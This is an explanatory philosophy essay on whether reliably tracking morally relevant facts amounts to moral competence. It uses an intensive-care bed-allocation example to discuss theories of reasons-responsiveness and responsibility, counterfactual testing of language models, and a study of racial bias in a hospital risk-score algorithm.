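# Moral competence and responsiveness to reasons: is reliably tracking morally relevant facts enough?

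## The question and the terms it needs

Moral competence is the ability to judge and act appropriately in moral matters because of the morally relevant facts. The idea comes from moral philosophy, where it is connected to older questions about responsibility, praise and moral knowledge. Researchers who test large language models (the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT) have recently taken it up too. Few people dispute that a competent agent has to notice morally relevant facts, such as that someone would get hurt or that someone made a promise. The dispute is over whether reliably noticing such facts and taking them properly into account is enough.

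### The last bed

A hospital has one free intensive-care bed and two patients who need it, and the officer on duty has to choose between them. Anna has septic shock and will probably die tonight without the bed, but with it she has a good chance of full recovery. Ben has pneumonia. He would probably survive the night on an ordinary ward, and the bed would improve his odds only a little. But this afternoon the officer promised Ben's family that he would get the next free bed. Ben is rich and arrived in an expensive suit, while Anna is poor and arrived in a torn coat.

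The choice should depend on how ill each of them is, how much each would gain and what the officer promised, not on the money or the clothes. Medical ethics makes a similar distinction. *Allocating limited health care resources*, an opinion in the American Medical Association's code of ethics, lists urgency, the likelihood and expected duration of benefit, and the change in quality of life as proper grounds for such decisions. It rules out social worth and other non-medical characteristics. *Ethical triage during the COVID-19 pandemic*, a guide for neurosurgeons, excludes wealth, insurance status and social status under any circumstances.

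Medical and social criteria are harder to separate than these lists suggest. *Ethical Guidance for Hard Decisions*, a review of early COVID-19 guidelines for intensive care, argues that there is no sharp line between them. The promise to Ben is neither a medical fact nor a personal trait, yet hospitals do treat prior commitments as binding. Under the Dutch intensive-care guideline, a unit should not, in principle, move out an admitted patient to make room for a new one. Scandinavian recommendations favour whoever stands to benefit most.

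Oerlemans, Wollersheim and colleagues (2016), in *Rationing in the intensive care unit in case of full bed occupancy*, gave Dutch intensive-care physicians a case of this conflict, in which an 18-year-old in the emergency room with suspected meningitis and sepsis needs a bed in a full unit. Half of those who answered said that their responsibility was to the patients they already had. Another 41% would transfer the patient likely to benefit least, and the rest would call in more nurses. Only about a fifth of the physicians invited took part, and the parallel with Ben is loose because an admitted patient has a stronger claim to a bed than a family with a promise. Still, the same physicians generally ranked physical condition, quality of life and the patient's wishes as the most important factors in admission, and cost as the least important, but they disagreed about how much a commitment weighs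 against a greater benefit.

### Reasons, agents and patients

A morally relevant fact is one that counts morally for or against an action. Philosophers usually put this in terms of reasons. A normative reason is a consideration that really counts in favour of an action, whereas a motivating reason is the consideration on which somebody acts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* (2016) illustrates the difference with a corrupt finance minister who introduces a tax on sugary drinks. The tax will reduce child obesity, which is a good reason for it, but she introduces it because it will help her husband's low-sugar drinks company. The officer could go wrong in the same way, by giving Anna the bed because Anna's brother sits on the hospital board.

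Philosophers disagree about whether facts that nobody could have known bear on what a person ought to do. Suppose Anna has an allergy that no test could have shown, and it will make the officer's standard treatment lethal. The same encyclopedia entry discusses a similar example from Judith Thomson, in which a person comes home and flips a light switch, and by a freak coincidence this badly burns a neighbour. Thomson accepted that the person ought not to have flipped it, but many others find that hard to accept. The dispute matters less for competence, since nobody would call the officer incompetent for missing the allergy. We should judge her competence against the facts she knows or could reasonably find out.

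The officer is a moral agent, which *Moral Agency without Consciousness* (Semler, 2025) defines roughly as an entity that can act from moral reasons and be morally responsible for its actions. A toddler can act but is not yet a moral agent, because toddlers lack moral concepts. A moral patient is a being whose interests count morally. Anna, Ben and the officer are all moral patients. The term is not medical, so Anna and Ben would still be moral patients if they were healthy. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (Freire, Nahon and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes moral competence from being a moral agent or a moral patient. Moral competence is the ability to pick out and evaluate morally relevant considerations, and having it does not settle whether something can bear responsibility or be harmed.

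### Three definitions of moral competence

An officer who allocates hospital beds in alphabetical order has one bed and two patients. Anna gets the bed because her name comes first, and a careful colleague might well have chosen her too. This is good moral performance, which means a morally appropriate judgement or action, however it was reached. It is not moral competence, because if the patients swapped names, the other one would get the bed, whatever their charts showed.

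The contrast between competence and performance comes from linguistics. Freire and colleagues explain that Noam Chomsky separated a speaker's underlying knowledge of a language (competence) from the use of that knowledge in concrete situations (performance). For example, a tired speaker who garbles a sentence still knows the grammar. In ethics, the worry is mostly about the opposite case, in which an agent performs well but has little underlying competence.

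Gary Watson's 2013 definition, which Semler quotes, is strictly a definition of moral agents, those who "can, to a significant extent, act effectively and competently in moral matters". Competence here comes in degrees and is shown in action, but the definition leaves open what it consists in. Watson adds that moral agents govern themselves and answer to others for what they do. Semler points out that Watson does not specify whether these features are part of moral agency or only means to acting competently.

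Julia Haas and colleagues offered a more specific account in *Nature* in February 2026, in a plan for testing language models. Their co-author Joshua May explained to the UAB Reporter (2026), his university's news service, that moral competence is the ability to produce morally appropriate outputs based on morally relevant considerations. A model would fall short if it merely imitated moral reasoning or could not tell relevant from irrelevant changes in a case. May's example is a lie to one's spouse, which becomes more acceptable if it protects a surprise party but not if it happens on a Monday.

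An "output" can be a verdict or a piece of advice, so this definition does not require anyone to act. The most important part of the definition is the link between considerations and output, and its exact wording matters. *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (2026) restates the idea as producing acceptable outputs for morally appropriate reasons, which is probably not equivalent, although it sounds similar. An officer who studies the charts closely because she fears an audit bases her decision on morally relevant considerations, but it is much harder to say whether she decides for morally appropriate reasons.

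Seth Lazar, a philosopher who runs a laboratory that tests language models, gives the most demanding of the three definitions in *Are Frontier Models Good at Ethics?* (July 2026). He defines normative competence as the ability to recognise, understand and act on reasons, and moral competence as the part of it that concerns moral reasons. He divides competence into two parts. Analytical competence is the ability to recognise and understand reasons, and so to know which actions they support. Practical competence is the disposition to take those actions. A person can know exactly what is right but be disinclined to do it, or reliably do the right thing despite being very bad at explaining reasons.

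Lazar also assesses competence by whether judgements are reasonable, meaning well reasoned and within a socially acceptable range, rather than by whether they match a list of correct answers. By that standard, an officer who keeps the promise to Ben and an officer who breaks it to save Anna could both be competent. *Discerning What Matters* (Kilov, Hendy and colleagues, 2025), an earlier paper from his group, defined moral competence more loosely as the ability to act in accordance with moral principles. Taken literally, that definition would count the alphabetical officer as competent on any night when alphabetical order happened to favour the right patient.

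Two more officers show how the definitions differ. The first analyses the case flawlessly and concludes that Anna should have the bed, but gives it to Ben because his family is shouting at her. She is competent by Haas's definition if the output in question is her judgement. By Lazar's, she has only the analytical half of competence, and she does not meet Watson's. The second officer cannot explain her choices at all, but they change as they should whenever the patients' conditions change. She seems to meet both Watson's definition and Haas's. By Lazar's, she has practical but not analytical competence.

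These differences affect judgments about machines. May does not believe that current AI systems have moral competence, while Lazar is increasingly confident that they have at least the analytical kind when they reason about single cases. The two views conflict less than they appear to, because Lazar claims only part of what his own definition requires.

### The sufficiency claim

The sufficiency claim is the view that reliably taking the morally relevant facts into account is enough for moral competence. How plausible it is depends on what "taking into account" covers. It can cover four things, each of which adds to the one before:

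1. The agent detects the morally relevant facts, reliably and across many different cases.
2. The agent treats those facts as reasons for or against the available actions.
3. The agent weighs these reasons against one another.
4. The agent acts as the weighing recommends, and does so because of it.

The first step alone is too weak. A billing clerk who records how ill each patient is, because severity sets the price, may detect that fact more accurately than the officer does, but doesn't treat it as a reason to help anyone. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemic Condition for Moral Responsibility* draws a related distinction between awareness of the features that make an action wrong and awareness that the action is wrong. The second step takes more than being aware of such features, but less than being aware that an action is wrong. A paramedic who sees a man in pain and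 reaches for the morphine treats the pain as a reason, and need not think about morality at all.

The third step, weighing, involves more than adding up reasons. A reason's force can change with the context, and some reasons may not be comparable. Some philosophers hold that certain moral reasons "silence" competing reasons, which then don't count at all. If Ben's family offered to buy the hospital a second ventilator in exchange for the bed, the machine would do real good, but many people would still refuse to count that as a reason to accept.

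The agent moves from thought to action in the fourth step. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Reasoning* (2003) treats this as a separate puzzle, alongside how people recognise moral considerations and how they deal with conflicts among them. In its first test of language models, Lazar's laboratory asked for relevant facts, reasons, an argument and a conclusion about what to do, which covers the first three steps but not the fourth. The words "because of it" are needed to exclude an officer who weighs everything correctly but gives Anna the bed because of a bribe.

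None of this requires slow, conscious deliberation. An experienced officer may look at two charts and simply see who needs the bed. Lazar allows that moral reasoning can involve "one thought too many", a phrase associated with the philosopher Bernard Williams. The steps describe what her choice depends on, and she may go through them in an instant.

### What critics say is missing

The version worth debating includes all four steps, but critics still think it requires too little. Freire and colleagues describe a strong sense of moral competence that applies only to agents capable of evaluation, motivation, responsibility and concern for others. An agent could apparently meet much of the four-step standard without being capable of concern for others.

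The first issue is motive. The officer who fears an audit detects the facts, weighs them as a good officer would and acts on the result, but she does so to keep her job. Haksar (1998) notes in *Moral agents* that, from the standpoint of Immanuel Kant's ethics, a rational egoist is at best "quasi-moral". A defender of the sufficiency claim can answer that this officer never took the second step, since she treats the audit, not Anna's danger, as a reason. If so, the claim already includes much of the demand for the right motive. If not, the defender has to explain why her motive doesn't matter.

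A different problem is that someone can weigh facts correctly without understanding why they matter. Suppose the officer gives each fact the weight that a wise senior colleague has told her to give it. Her decisions are excellent, but she has no idea why a promise should count for anything. She might not know what to do in a case the colleague had not foreseen.

Other critics would ask whether the officer feels anything. Semler lists several who think a machine can't be a moral agent without feelings or experience. Rodogno thinks one needs moral emotions to understand that something is wrong. Véliz calls algorithms "moral zombies" because without sentience they lack autonomy and responsiveness to reasons. The property at issue is usually phenomenal consciousness, which means having experiences that feel like something to the one who has them, and Semler denies that moral agency requires it.

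The officer may also have a moral doubt: she could know everything about Anna and Ben and still be unsure whether a promise can outweigh a much better chance of saving a life. The third step is to weigh the two, which doesn't help if she doubts the weights. Physicians are in no better position. In an earlier study of Scandinavian physicians, none chose to turn the 18-year-old away, although half of the Dutch physicians had, and 67% of the Scandinavians would have moved another patient out. More medical facts would not obviously have led the two groups to agree. The officer still has to assign the bed tonight, and how she handles her doubt is arguably part of her competence.

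## Reasons-responsiveness as a condition of responsibility

Philosophers have developed accounts of responsiveness to reasons mainly to settle when a person is morally responsible for what she does, and so open to praise or blame for it. Many of them think she must be able to recognise and respond to moral considerations, an ability that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility* calls moral competence. If they are right, a theory of responsibility should show how well an agent has to respond to reasons, and whether responding to them is enough. Philosophers disagree a good deal about how responsive she must be, and some deny that blame requires moral competence at all.

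### The mechanism behind an action

John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza gave the most influential account in *Responsibility and Control* (1998), building on a kind of example that Harry Frankfurt introduced in 1969. Take again the officer who gives in to the shouting of Ben's family. Suppose the hospital's director wanted Ben to get the bed, and had secretly put a device in the officer's brain that would have made her choose him if she had leaned towards Anna. She never did, so the device stayed off. She could not have given Anna the bed, yet she seems just as responsible as she would be without the device.

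Critics ask how the director could know in advance whom she would choose. If some earlier state of her brain guaranteed her choice, people who think determinism rules out responsibility will not agree that she was responsible. If nothing guaranteed it, perhaps she could have chosen Anna. Fischer and Ravizza still conclude that responsibility does not require the ability to do otherwise.

This is a problem for accounts that base responsibility on responsiveness to reasons. With the device in place, the officer would have given Ben the bed whatever the charts showed, so she is not responsive to reasons. Fischer and Ravizza therefore assess the process that actually produced the action, which they call the mechanism. Here the mechanism is her ordinary deliberation, which could have come out differently if the reasons had been different. To test a mechanism, they hold it fixed, vary the reasons,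 and ask which reasons the agent would have recognised and how she would have acted. An agent has "guidance control" of an action when it comes from her own, moderately reasons-responsive mechanism. Fischer and Ravizza (2000), in *Replies*, concede that they have no worked-out theory for distinguishing kinds of mechanism and that they rely on intuition to tell them apart.

A mechanism becomes the agent's own when she takes responsibility for it. To do this, she has to see herself as the source of her actions and as a fair target of praise and blame, and to base this view on the evidence. Alfred Mele objected with the case of Phil, a philosopher who sincerely believes that nobody is ever responsible but otherwise seems as responsible as anyone. In response, Fischer was willing to drop the "fair target" requirement in *The Free Will Revolution (Continued)* (2006).

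Fischer and Ravizza think responsibility requires ownership as well as responsiveness to reasons. They imagine Mary, a firm supporter of abortion rights, in whom a surgeon secretly implants a set of preferences against abortion. The new preferences are responsive to reasons, because Mary would support abortion if she recognised good reasons to do so. Their intuition is that she is not responsible for acting on these preferences, at least until she has made them her own. Michael Bratman had suggested that, in a similar case, the surgeon might have created a responsible agent.

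Whoever is right about Mary, competence seems to depend less on a person's history than responsibility does. If a surgeon implanted excellent moral judgement in the officer, she would then be competent, even if she deserved no credit for it.

### Strong, weak and moderate responsiveness

Fischer and Ravizza distinguish three levels of responsiveness that responsibility might require of the mechanism. In their definitions, a "sufficient" reason is one strong enough to settle what to do.

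- **Strong responsiveness:** whenever there is sufficient reason to act differently, the agent recognises it and acts on it.
- **Weak responsiveness:** there is at least one possible situation in which the agent recognises a sufficient reason to act differently and acts on it.
- **Moderate responsiveness:** the agent recognises sufficient reasons in an understandable pattern, some of them moral reasons, and there is at least one possible situation in which she acts on one.

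If Anna's danger was a sufficient reason to give her the bed, the officer's mechanism is not strongly responsive, because the officer recognized that reason and still gave in to the shouting. If responsibility required strong responsiveness, the officer would have an excuse, and so would everyone else who acts against what they know they should do.

The weak version, by contrast, demands too little. Suppose the officer's deliberation is erratic. She would have given Anna the bed if Anna's risk of dying that night had been 90%, but at 95% she would have seen no sufficient reason to. The 90% case alone makes her mechanism weakly responsive. Todd and Tognazzini (2008), in *A Problem for Guidance Control*, use the example of a concert-goer who buys a ticket for $50. She would see that $5 million is too much to pay, but not that $6 million is. Someone like this hasn't understood how reasons fit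 together. Fischer and Ravizza started with weak responsiveness as a first approximation, then replaced it with the moderate version.

Moderate responsiveness combines regular receptivity with weak reactivity. Receptivity is the ability to recognise reasons. It is regular when it follows an understandable pattern, even an imperfect one, so that someone who accepts one reason as sufficient also accepts a stronger one. Reactivity is the ability to choose and act on recognised reasons. It need only be weak, which means that there is at least one possible situation in which the person would act on a sufficient reason to do otherwise. An ordinary officer easily meets both conditions. She knows that Anna's claim to the bed gets stronger as her danger increases, and that the promise would stop counting if Ben's family released the officer from it. If Anna had been minutes from death, the officer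 would have ignored the shouting and given Anna the bed. She is therefore responsible for giving it to Ben.

The requirement that some of the reasons be moral excludes a different officer, who recognises only threats to her career. Her receptivity is orderly, since she always sees a bigger threat as a stronger reason. But she doesn't see Anna's danger or a promise as a reason in itself. Fischer and Ravizza don't want to hold an agent morally responsible if she doesn't recognise moral considerations.

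They do not require reactivity to moral reasons specifically; reactivity to any kind of reason is enough. An officer who sees every moral reason clearly but would change course only to protect her job can still have guidance control. She would fail the fourth step of the sufficiency claim, because moral reasons never move her. Moderate responsiveness is therefore a minimum condition for holding someone responsible, well below what most people would call moral competence.

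### Is reactivity all of a piece?

Fischer and Ravizza require a whole pattern of recognition but only one reaction because they think reactivity is "all of a piece": a mechanism that can react to one sufficient reason can react to any of them. On this view, if the officer would defy the family for a patient who was minutes from death, she is able to defy them and could have done so tonight. Fischer and Ravizza do not say the same of receptivity, since people often recognize some reasons and miss others.

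Mele's counterexample is Fred, whose agoraphobia has kept him indoors for ten years despite his family's persuasion and incentives. Fred misses his daughter's wedding. But he fears raging fires even more than going out, so if his house had been on fire that day, he would have left it and gone to the wedding. That one situation makes him weakly reactive, so Fischer and Ravizza have to count him responsible for staying at home, though Mele doubts that he is.

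In their reply, Fischer and Ravizza accept that Fred is responsible but deny that he is to blame. His fear is strong but not irresistible, which distinguishes him from a person whose brain someone else controls. They point out that people can be responsible for morally neutral acts, so responsibility does not imply blame. The distinction between responsibility and blame is sound, but missing the wedding was not a neutral act. If Fred is responsible for it but not blameworthy, something other than guidance control must explain why he is not to blame. Fischer and Ravizza acknowledge that they have left a theory of blameworthiness for later.

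By 2006 Fischer was open to a stronger reactivity condition. He suggested "spheres of responsiveness", in which a reaction to some very remote and drastic situation might not count towards responsibility, though he admitted that the borders of the spheres would be hard to draw. He thought this was consistent with the idea that reactivity is all of a piece, because someone who can react to any reason may still find it very difficult to do so in a particular context. The idea survives but loses most of its use, because Fischer and Ravizza introduced it so that one reaction in any situation would be enough, and on the revised view it no longer is.

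Michael McKenna objected to the reactivity condition on similar grounds in 2005. He suggested strengthening it but noted that it could still be weaker than the receptivity condition. *Moral Responsibility and Motivational Mechanisms* goes further and argues that responsibility requires much more control than Fischer and Ravizza claim.

According to Metapsychology's review of his collected essays, *Agency and Answerability*, Gary Watson worries that Fischer and Ravizza turn addiction into a cognitive problem when it is really a motivational one. The worry can be reconstructed as follows. Nearly every addict would turn down a drug at gunpoint, and so counts as able to react to reasons in general. If addiction reduces responsibility, it can then do so only by preventing addicts from seeing the reasons to stop, but many addicts see those reasons perfectly well.

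Receptivity also has problems. Todd and Tognazzini describe Tony, who slaps someone to amuse a friend. Tony can recognise that other people's pain is a reason not to slap them but, inexplicably, cannot recognise that his victim's pain is such a reason. His receptivity still counts as regular because the pattern need not be perfect, and he is reactive because he does hold back from slapping others. He therefore has guidance control on Fischer and Ravizza's account, although he could not have recognised the reason against what he did. They might answer that such an odd pattern is not understandable. But then Tony would also not be responsible for slapping another person, such as Jessica, even though he recognises the reason not to slap her.

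One possible repair is to assume that anyone who can recognise one reason of a certain type can recognise all reasons of that type. Todd and Tognazzini find this appealing. If a friend admits that he shouldn't have broken his promise to Jim, but claims he can't see what was wrong with breaking one to Jill, he is probably being obstinate. But they can rebuild their example with a Tony who can't recognise any reasons to do with pain but is receptive to all others.

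Their last suggestion is that the agent must be able to recognise the specific reason he ignored. This requirement matters for competence as well as blame. An officer might respond correctly to a patient's danger except when the patient wears a torn coat. Even if her overall record were excellent, it would be wrong to call her competent to decide about Anna.

### From mechanisms to agents

McKenna, Carolina Sartorio and others have since developed versions that assess the agent instead of the mechanism. Brink and Nelkin (2013), in *Fairness and the Architecture of Responsibility*, take this approach because they think excuses depend on what the agent herself was capable of. They also reject the asymmetry between receptivity and reactivity. Their moderately responsive agent regularly recognises sufficient reasons and regularly acts on them. "Regularly" is deliberately vague and covers a wide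 range between always and once.

Brink and Nelkin suggest sorting possible situations into groups before judging what an agent can do. If fear stood in her way, it may be best to consider only situations that involve fear of a similar kind or strength. This seems a better way to handle Fred's case than calling him responsible but not to blame. The relevant test is whether he would go out for something about as important as a wedding, and ten years of failed incentives suggest that he would not. What he would do in a fire hardly matters. For the officer, the relevant test is how she deals with other angry families.

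Some philosophers use the term "normative competence" for the ability that responsible agents need. They divide it into a cognitive capacity to tell right from wrong and a volitional capacity to act accordingly. Both capacities appear in criminal law. The M'Naghten rule, from an English case of 1843, excuses a defendant who could not tell right from wrong at the time. The American Model Penal Code also excuses a defendant who, because of mental disease or defect, lacked substantial capacity to conform his conduct to the law. Phineas Gage, a nineteenth-century railway worker, may have lost some of the volitional capacity when an explosion drove an iron bar through his skull. Afterwards he had great difficulty doing what he judged he ought to do.

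The legal theorist Stephen Morse is sceptical about the volitional capacity. He argues, among other things, that no urge is irresistible, because a serious enough threat would make anyone resist. Brink and Nelkin see a similar scepticism in Fischer and Ravizza's treatment of reactivity. They reply that Morse concentrates on urges and overlooks other ways the will can fail, such as paralysing fear, severe depression and brain damage like Gage's.

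Brink and Nelkin hold that responsibility depends on having these capacities, not on using them well. If it required using them well, wrongdoers could not be held responsible, because they failed to do so. The sufficiency claim, by contrast, is about agents who do use them well. A cruel man may have all the capacities Brink and Nelkin require and still ignore other people's suffering all his life. He is competent enough to blame, even though he does not reliably act on moral reasons.

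Normative competence isn't enough for blame on their account either. An agent also needs a fair opportunity to avoid doing wrong, which someone else can take away. If Ben's brother held a gun to the officer's head, she would still be competent but would have an excuse. Husak (2025), in *Is Fair Opportunity a Comprehensive Theory of Responsibility?*, argues that Brink's later version of the theory also fails to explain why ignorance matters, because someone can be able to tell right from wrong in general and still not know that a particular act is wrong.

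### Wolf and the dictator's son

Susan Wolf thinks responsibility requires more than the ability to act on one's own values. According to Fischer and Ravizza's (1992) review of her book *Freedom within Reason* (1990), she starts with people who seem not to be responsible, such as kleptomaniacs and people acting under hypnosis or duress. One explanation is that their actions do not come from their "real selves", meaning the values by which they would govern their desires. Watson defended a view of this kind in 1975. Wolf thinks it is incomplete, and she illustrates this with the case of JoJo.

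In Wolf's example, JoJo's father is an evil dictator who raises him to be the same sort of man. JoJo becomes a sadistic tyrant who imprisons and tortures his subjects. He wants to do these things and is happy that he wants to. His actions express his real self as fully as anyone's do, but Wolf argues that it may be unfair to hold him responsible, because his upbringing left him unable to see that they are wrong. She thinks his childhood matters only because of what it did to his moral competence.

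Wolf's Reason View holds that a responsible agent must be able to form her values "on the basis of what is True and Good". Many philosophers agree that impaired moral competence reduces responsibility, often because they think it unfair to expect people to avoid wrongs they cannot recognise. Wolf's argument is harder to apply to real people, because it covers only those who could not help being mistaken, and a wrongdoer who has never questioned his values might still have been able to question them.

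On Wolf's view, an agent deserves blame only if she could have done the right thing for the right reasons. If she did do the right thing for the right reasons, she deserves full praise, even if she could not have failed to respond to those reasons. Suppose a nurse is so devoted to her patients that she is psychologically incapable of abandoning one. This is no reason to withhold praise from her, but Wolf does think JoJo's inability to be kind is a reason not to blame him.

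The officer with the device in her brain is a problem for this asymmetry, because she still seems blameworthy even though she could not have given Anna the bed. Someone who agrees with Wolf could reply that the officer kept the ability to choose well and that the device would only have prevented her from using it.

### Blame without competence

T. M. Scanlon and Matthew Talbert think that JoJo is open to blame even if he cannot recognise the wrong he does. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy groups them with the "attributionists", who hold that a person is blameworthy when her behaviour reflects her objectionable judgements or attitudes. JoJo tortures people because he judges that their pain does not count against doing so. That judgement is his, wherever he got it, and his victims have good reason to object to it. Talbert and some others understand blame as a form of moral protest, which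 can be legitimate even when the wrongdoer cannot see its point.

Neil Levy and David Shoemaker reply that JoJo may not be capable of the kind of wrong that blame responds to. They argue that failing to respect somebody is not always disrespect, because disrespect requires understanding the norm one violates. Critics also object that attributionists reduce blame to a negative judgement of someone's character. The two sides agree about what JoJo is like. Part of their disagreement is over whether blame mainly expresses a judgement about him or also makes a demand that he must be able to understand.

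Watson distinguishes two kinds of responsibility. An action is attributable to a person when it shows what she values. She is accountable for it when others may fairly demand better of her and treat her adversely if she does not comply. Watson thinks attributability matters a great deal morally, but demands and sanctions raise questions of fairness that appraisal alone does not. Brink and Nelkin give the example of a man who acts from real malice but whose serious mental illness has left him unable to make competent decisions. His victim may reasonably still have hard feelings towards him, though resentment tends to fade when she learns of the illness.

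On this view JoJo's cruelty is attributable to him, but he may not be accountable for it. An agent can also be morally competent without being liable to blame, like the officer with a gun to her head or an officer who decides well. So the fact that blaming an agent would be unfair or pointless does not show that it lacks moral competence. Attributionists would add that someone can deserve blame without having much competence.

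### Free will and moral cognition

In *Can AI systems have free will?* (2025), the philosopher Christian List also distinguishes free will from the capacity for moral responsibility. He sets three conditions for free will: the agent must act on goals and something like beliefs, have alternatives to choose from, and have beliefs, desires and intentions that make the difference to what it does. He thinks an AI system meets these conditions if describing it as a choosing agent explains its behaviour clearly better than a purely mechanical description. A thermostat and a chess computer fail this test because a mechanical description explains their behaviour perfectly well.

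List disagrees with Fischer and Ravizza because he holds that moral responsibility requires free will, and that free will requires alternatives. He argues that when Martin Luther allegedly said he could "do no other", Luther did have an alternative, but could not have taken it without abandoning his values. A deterministic program can have alternatives too. Its exact physical state may allow only one next step, but a description in terms of beliefs and goals leaves out much of the physical detail and so allows several.

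Others doubt that a designed system could be a moral agent, however it behaves. Deborah Johnson holds that computer systems will always be products of human decisions, no matter how independently they operate (examined in Behdadi and Munthe 2020, *A Normative Approach to Artificial Moral Agency*). Fischer and Ravizza's judgment about Mary rests on a related idea about where an agent's values come from, although they allow that Mary could later make her new values her own.

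List does not treat free will as sufficient for moral responsibility. Great apes plausibly meet his three conditions for free will, but people do not hold them morally responsible because apes largely lack the capacity for moral cognition. He treats this capacity as part of moral agency but says little else about what it consists of. A sophisticated program that allocated hospital beds might meet the three conditions if the best explanation of its behaviour was that it chose between patients to keep every bed full. To be morally responsible for turning Anna away, it would also need to be able to think about her death in moral terms.

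## What it takes to track a morally relevant fact

An officer who nearly always gives the bed to the sicker patient may be responding to how ill the patients are, or to something that usually goes along with illness, such as a thick file. Her record could look much the same either way, but the sufficiency claim is about an officer who responds to the illness itself.

### Four meanings of "reliably tracks"

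People who say that an agent reliably tracks a fact may mean any of four things:

- **Accuracy:** the agent's verdicts are usually right.
- **Correlation:** the verdicts tend to go together with the fact.
- **Dependence:** the verdicts would change if the fact changed.
- **Response to a reason:** the verdicts change with the fact because the agent represents the fact as a reason.

When the same answer is right most of the time, verdicts can be accurate without correlating with the facts. Suppose that 5 of every 100 people who walk into a clinic need urgent care. A nurse who sends everybody home is right about 95 of them, but her verdicts don't depend on how ill anyone is. A more cautious nurse keeps 50 people, including all 5 urgent cases, and sends the other 50 home. He is right about only 55 people, but his verdicts correlate with illness, and patients who need urgent care are better off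 seeing him.

Philosophers usually use "tracking" to mean dependence. A thermostat tracks the temperature in this sense, because the heating would be off if the room were warmer. But a thermostat doesn't have reasons in the way that people do. In *Knowing full well*, the philosopher Ernest Sosa (2008) allows that a thermostat has an aim, but denies that the aim gives it motivating reasons, except metaphorically.

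### A thousand pairs of patients

Imagine 1,000 pairs of patients, each pair competing for one bed. The patient in greater need has more past hospital visits in 900 of the pairs and fewer in the other 100. Assume for simplicity that the bed should always go to whoever needs it more.

An officer who follows need is right about all 1,000 pairs. An officer who follows visits is right about 900 of them, or 90%, but she is wrong about all 100 pairs in which need and visits diverge. An officer who followed need but made random mistakes in one case out of ten would also score 90% overall, but she would score about 90% on the diverging pairs too.

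The overall score hides this difference, and a small test may miss it altogether. An examiner who drew 20 pairs at random would have about a one in eight chance of drawing none of the 100, in which case the officer who follows visits would get full marks. It is quicker to take a single pair and change one fact at a time. Suppose that Anna starts with both the greater need and more visits:

| Change | Greater need | More visits | Officer who follows need | Officer who follows visits |
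|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Anna | Anna | Anna | Anna |
| Swap need only | Ben | Anna | Ben | Anna |
| Swap visits only | Anna | Ben | Anna | Ben |
| Swap both | Ben | Ben | Ben | Ben |

An examiner can tell the two officers apart by swapping either fact alone, but not by swapping both, so an examiner who exchanged the two complete charts would not learn which fact each officer follows. Researchers now use the one-change method on language models.

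The method has limits because officers detect need through signs, such as a blood pressure reading or the word "shock" on a chart. An officer who switches to Ben when the examiner edits the chart might be responding to that word rather than to Ben's need. Each test can rule out a sign as the explanation only if it varies that sign independently of need.

What the examiner holds fixed also matters. If Anna had been healthier for the past five years, she would have had fewer visits, and the officer who follows visits might well have chosen Ben. In that sense, the officer's verdict depends on Anna's need. But if Anna's condition had improved only tonight, her past visits would have been the same, and so would the verdict. To find out whether an officer's verdict depends on need itself, the examiner has to vary need while holding the visits fixed.

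### When cost stood in for need

A commercial algorithm had much the same fault as the officer who follows visits. In the 2010s, American hospitals used its risk scores to choose patients for programmes that gave people with complex needs extra nursing and appointments. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (2019), compared the scores with the health records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at one large academic hospital.

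The algorithm had no information about race. It predicted well how much each patient would cost in the coming year. Black and White patients with the same score went on to cost roughly the same. But Black patients cost an average of $1,801 a year less than White patients with the same number of chronic illnesses. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest several causes, including barriers to getting care and lower trust in the health system. Because of this difference in cost, Black patients had to be sicker to get the same score. At the score where patients automatically qualified for the programme, Black patients had 4.8 chronic illnesses on average, compared with 3.8 for White patients.

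The researchers then simulated a fairer system by replacing healthier White patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it, until Black and White patients at the cut-off were equally ill. The Black share of those who qualified rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. The diverging cases were concentrated in one group, which therefore bore most of the harm, whereas in the example of the 1,000 pairs they could be scattered at random.

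Ordinary measures of predictive quality did not reveal the problem. Obermeyer and colleagues trained three new algorithms in the same way, one to predict total costs, one to predict avoidable costs and one to predict the number of active chronic conditions. Each algorithm predicted all three outcomes reasonably well. Yet Black patients made up 14.1% of the highest-risk group for the algorithm trained to predict total costs and 26.7% for the one trained to predict chronic conditions.

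Doctors had some say over who joined the programme, but they corrected little of the bias. Black patients made up 19.2% of those enrolled. Picking at random among patients with similar scores would have produced 18.3%, and picking those with the worst predicted health would have produced 26.9%. The manufacturer confirmed the bias in its own data on 3.7 million patients. Working with the researchers, it found that a new target that combined predictions of health and cost reduced the bias by 84%.

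The number of chronic conditions is a stand-in for need, and Obermeyer and colleagues say that there is no single precise way to measure health. A human officer also has to judge need by its signs, so relying on a stand-in can't be incompetent in itself. Her competence depends on whether she treats the stand-in as evidence of need. Suppose she learns that Anna has few past visits because the hospital is four hours from her home. The officer will now give visits less weight if she was using them as evidence of need, but if she was just following visits, she won't see why the distance matters.

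### Nozick's conditions for tracking what is right

Robert Nozick gave a precise account of dependence in *Philosophical Explanations* (1981), beginning with knowledge. He held that someone who knows something would not believe it if it were false, and would believe it if it were true. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry "Philosophical Explanations" explains these conditionals in terms of "close possible worlds", situations much like the actual one. If a belief is true by accident, there is a close world where it is false and the person still holds it.

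Nozick then extended the idea to action. A Harvard handout, *Nozick’s Philosophical Explanations* (2019), starts with the simplest version. A person's act tracks rightness if the act is right, she does it, and two conditionals hold:

1. If the act weren't right, she wouldn't do it.
2. If the act were right, she would do it.

This version fails whether "right" means permitted or mandatory. Suppose it means permitted, and a donor may give to either of two charities. She gives to one, but might easily have given to the other, so she fails the second conditional without having done anything wrong. Now suppose it means mandatory, and she must give to the first charity. If she had been free to choose, she would still have given to it. She fails the first conditional, again without fault. Nozick therefore used a different word in each:

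1. If the act weren't permitted, she wouldn't do it.
2. If the act were mandatory, she would do it.

The officer who follows visits fails the first of these. If Anna's need fell below Ben's tonight, this officer would still give Anna the bed, although that would no longer be permitted. A timid officer could fail only the second. She would never give the bed to the wrong patient, but she gives it to Anna only because a colleague happens to walk past and urges her to. Without the colleague, she would have left the bed empty, although Anna needed it just as much.

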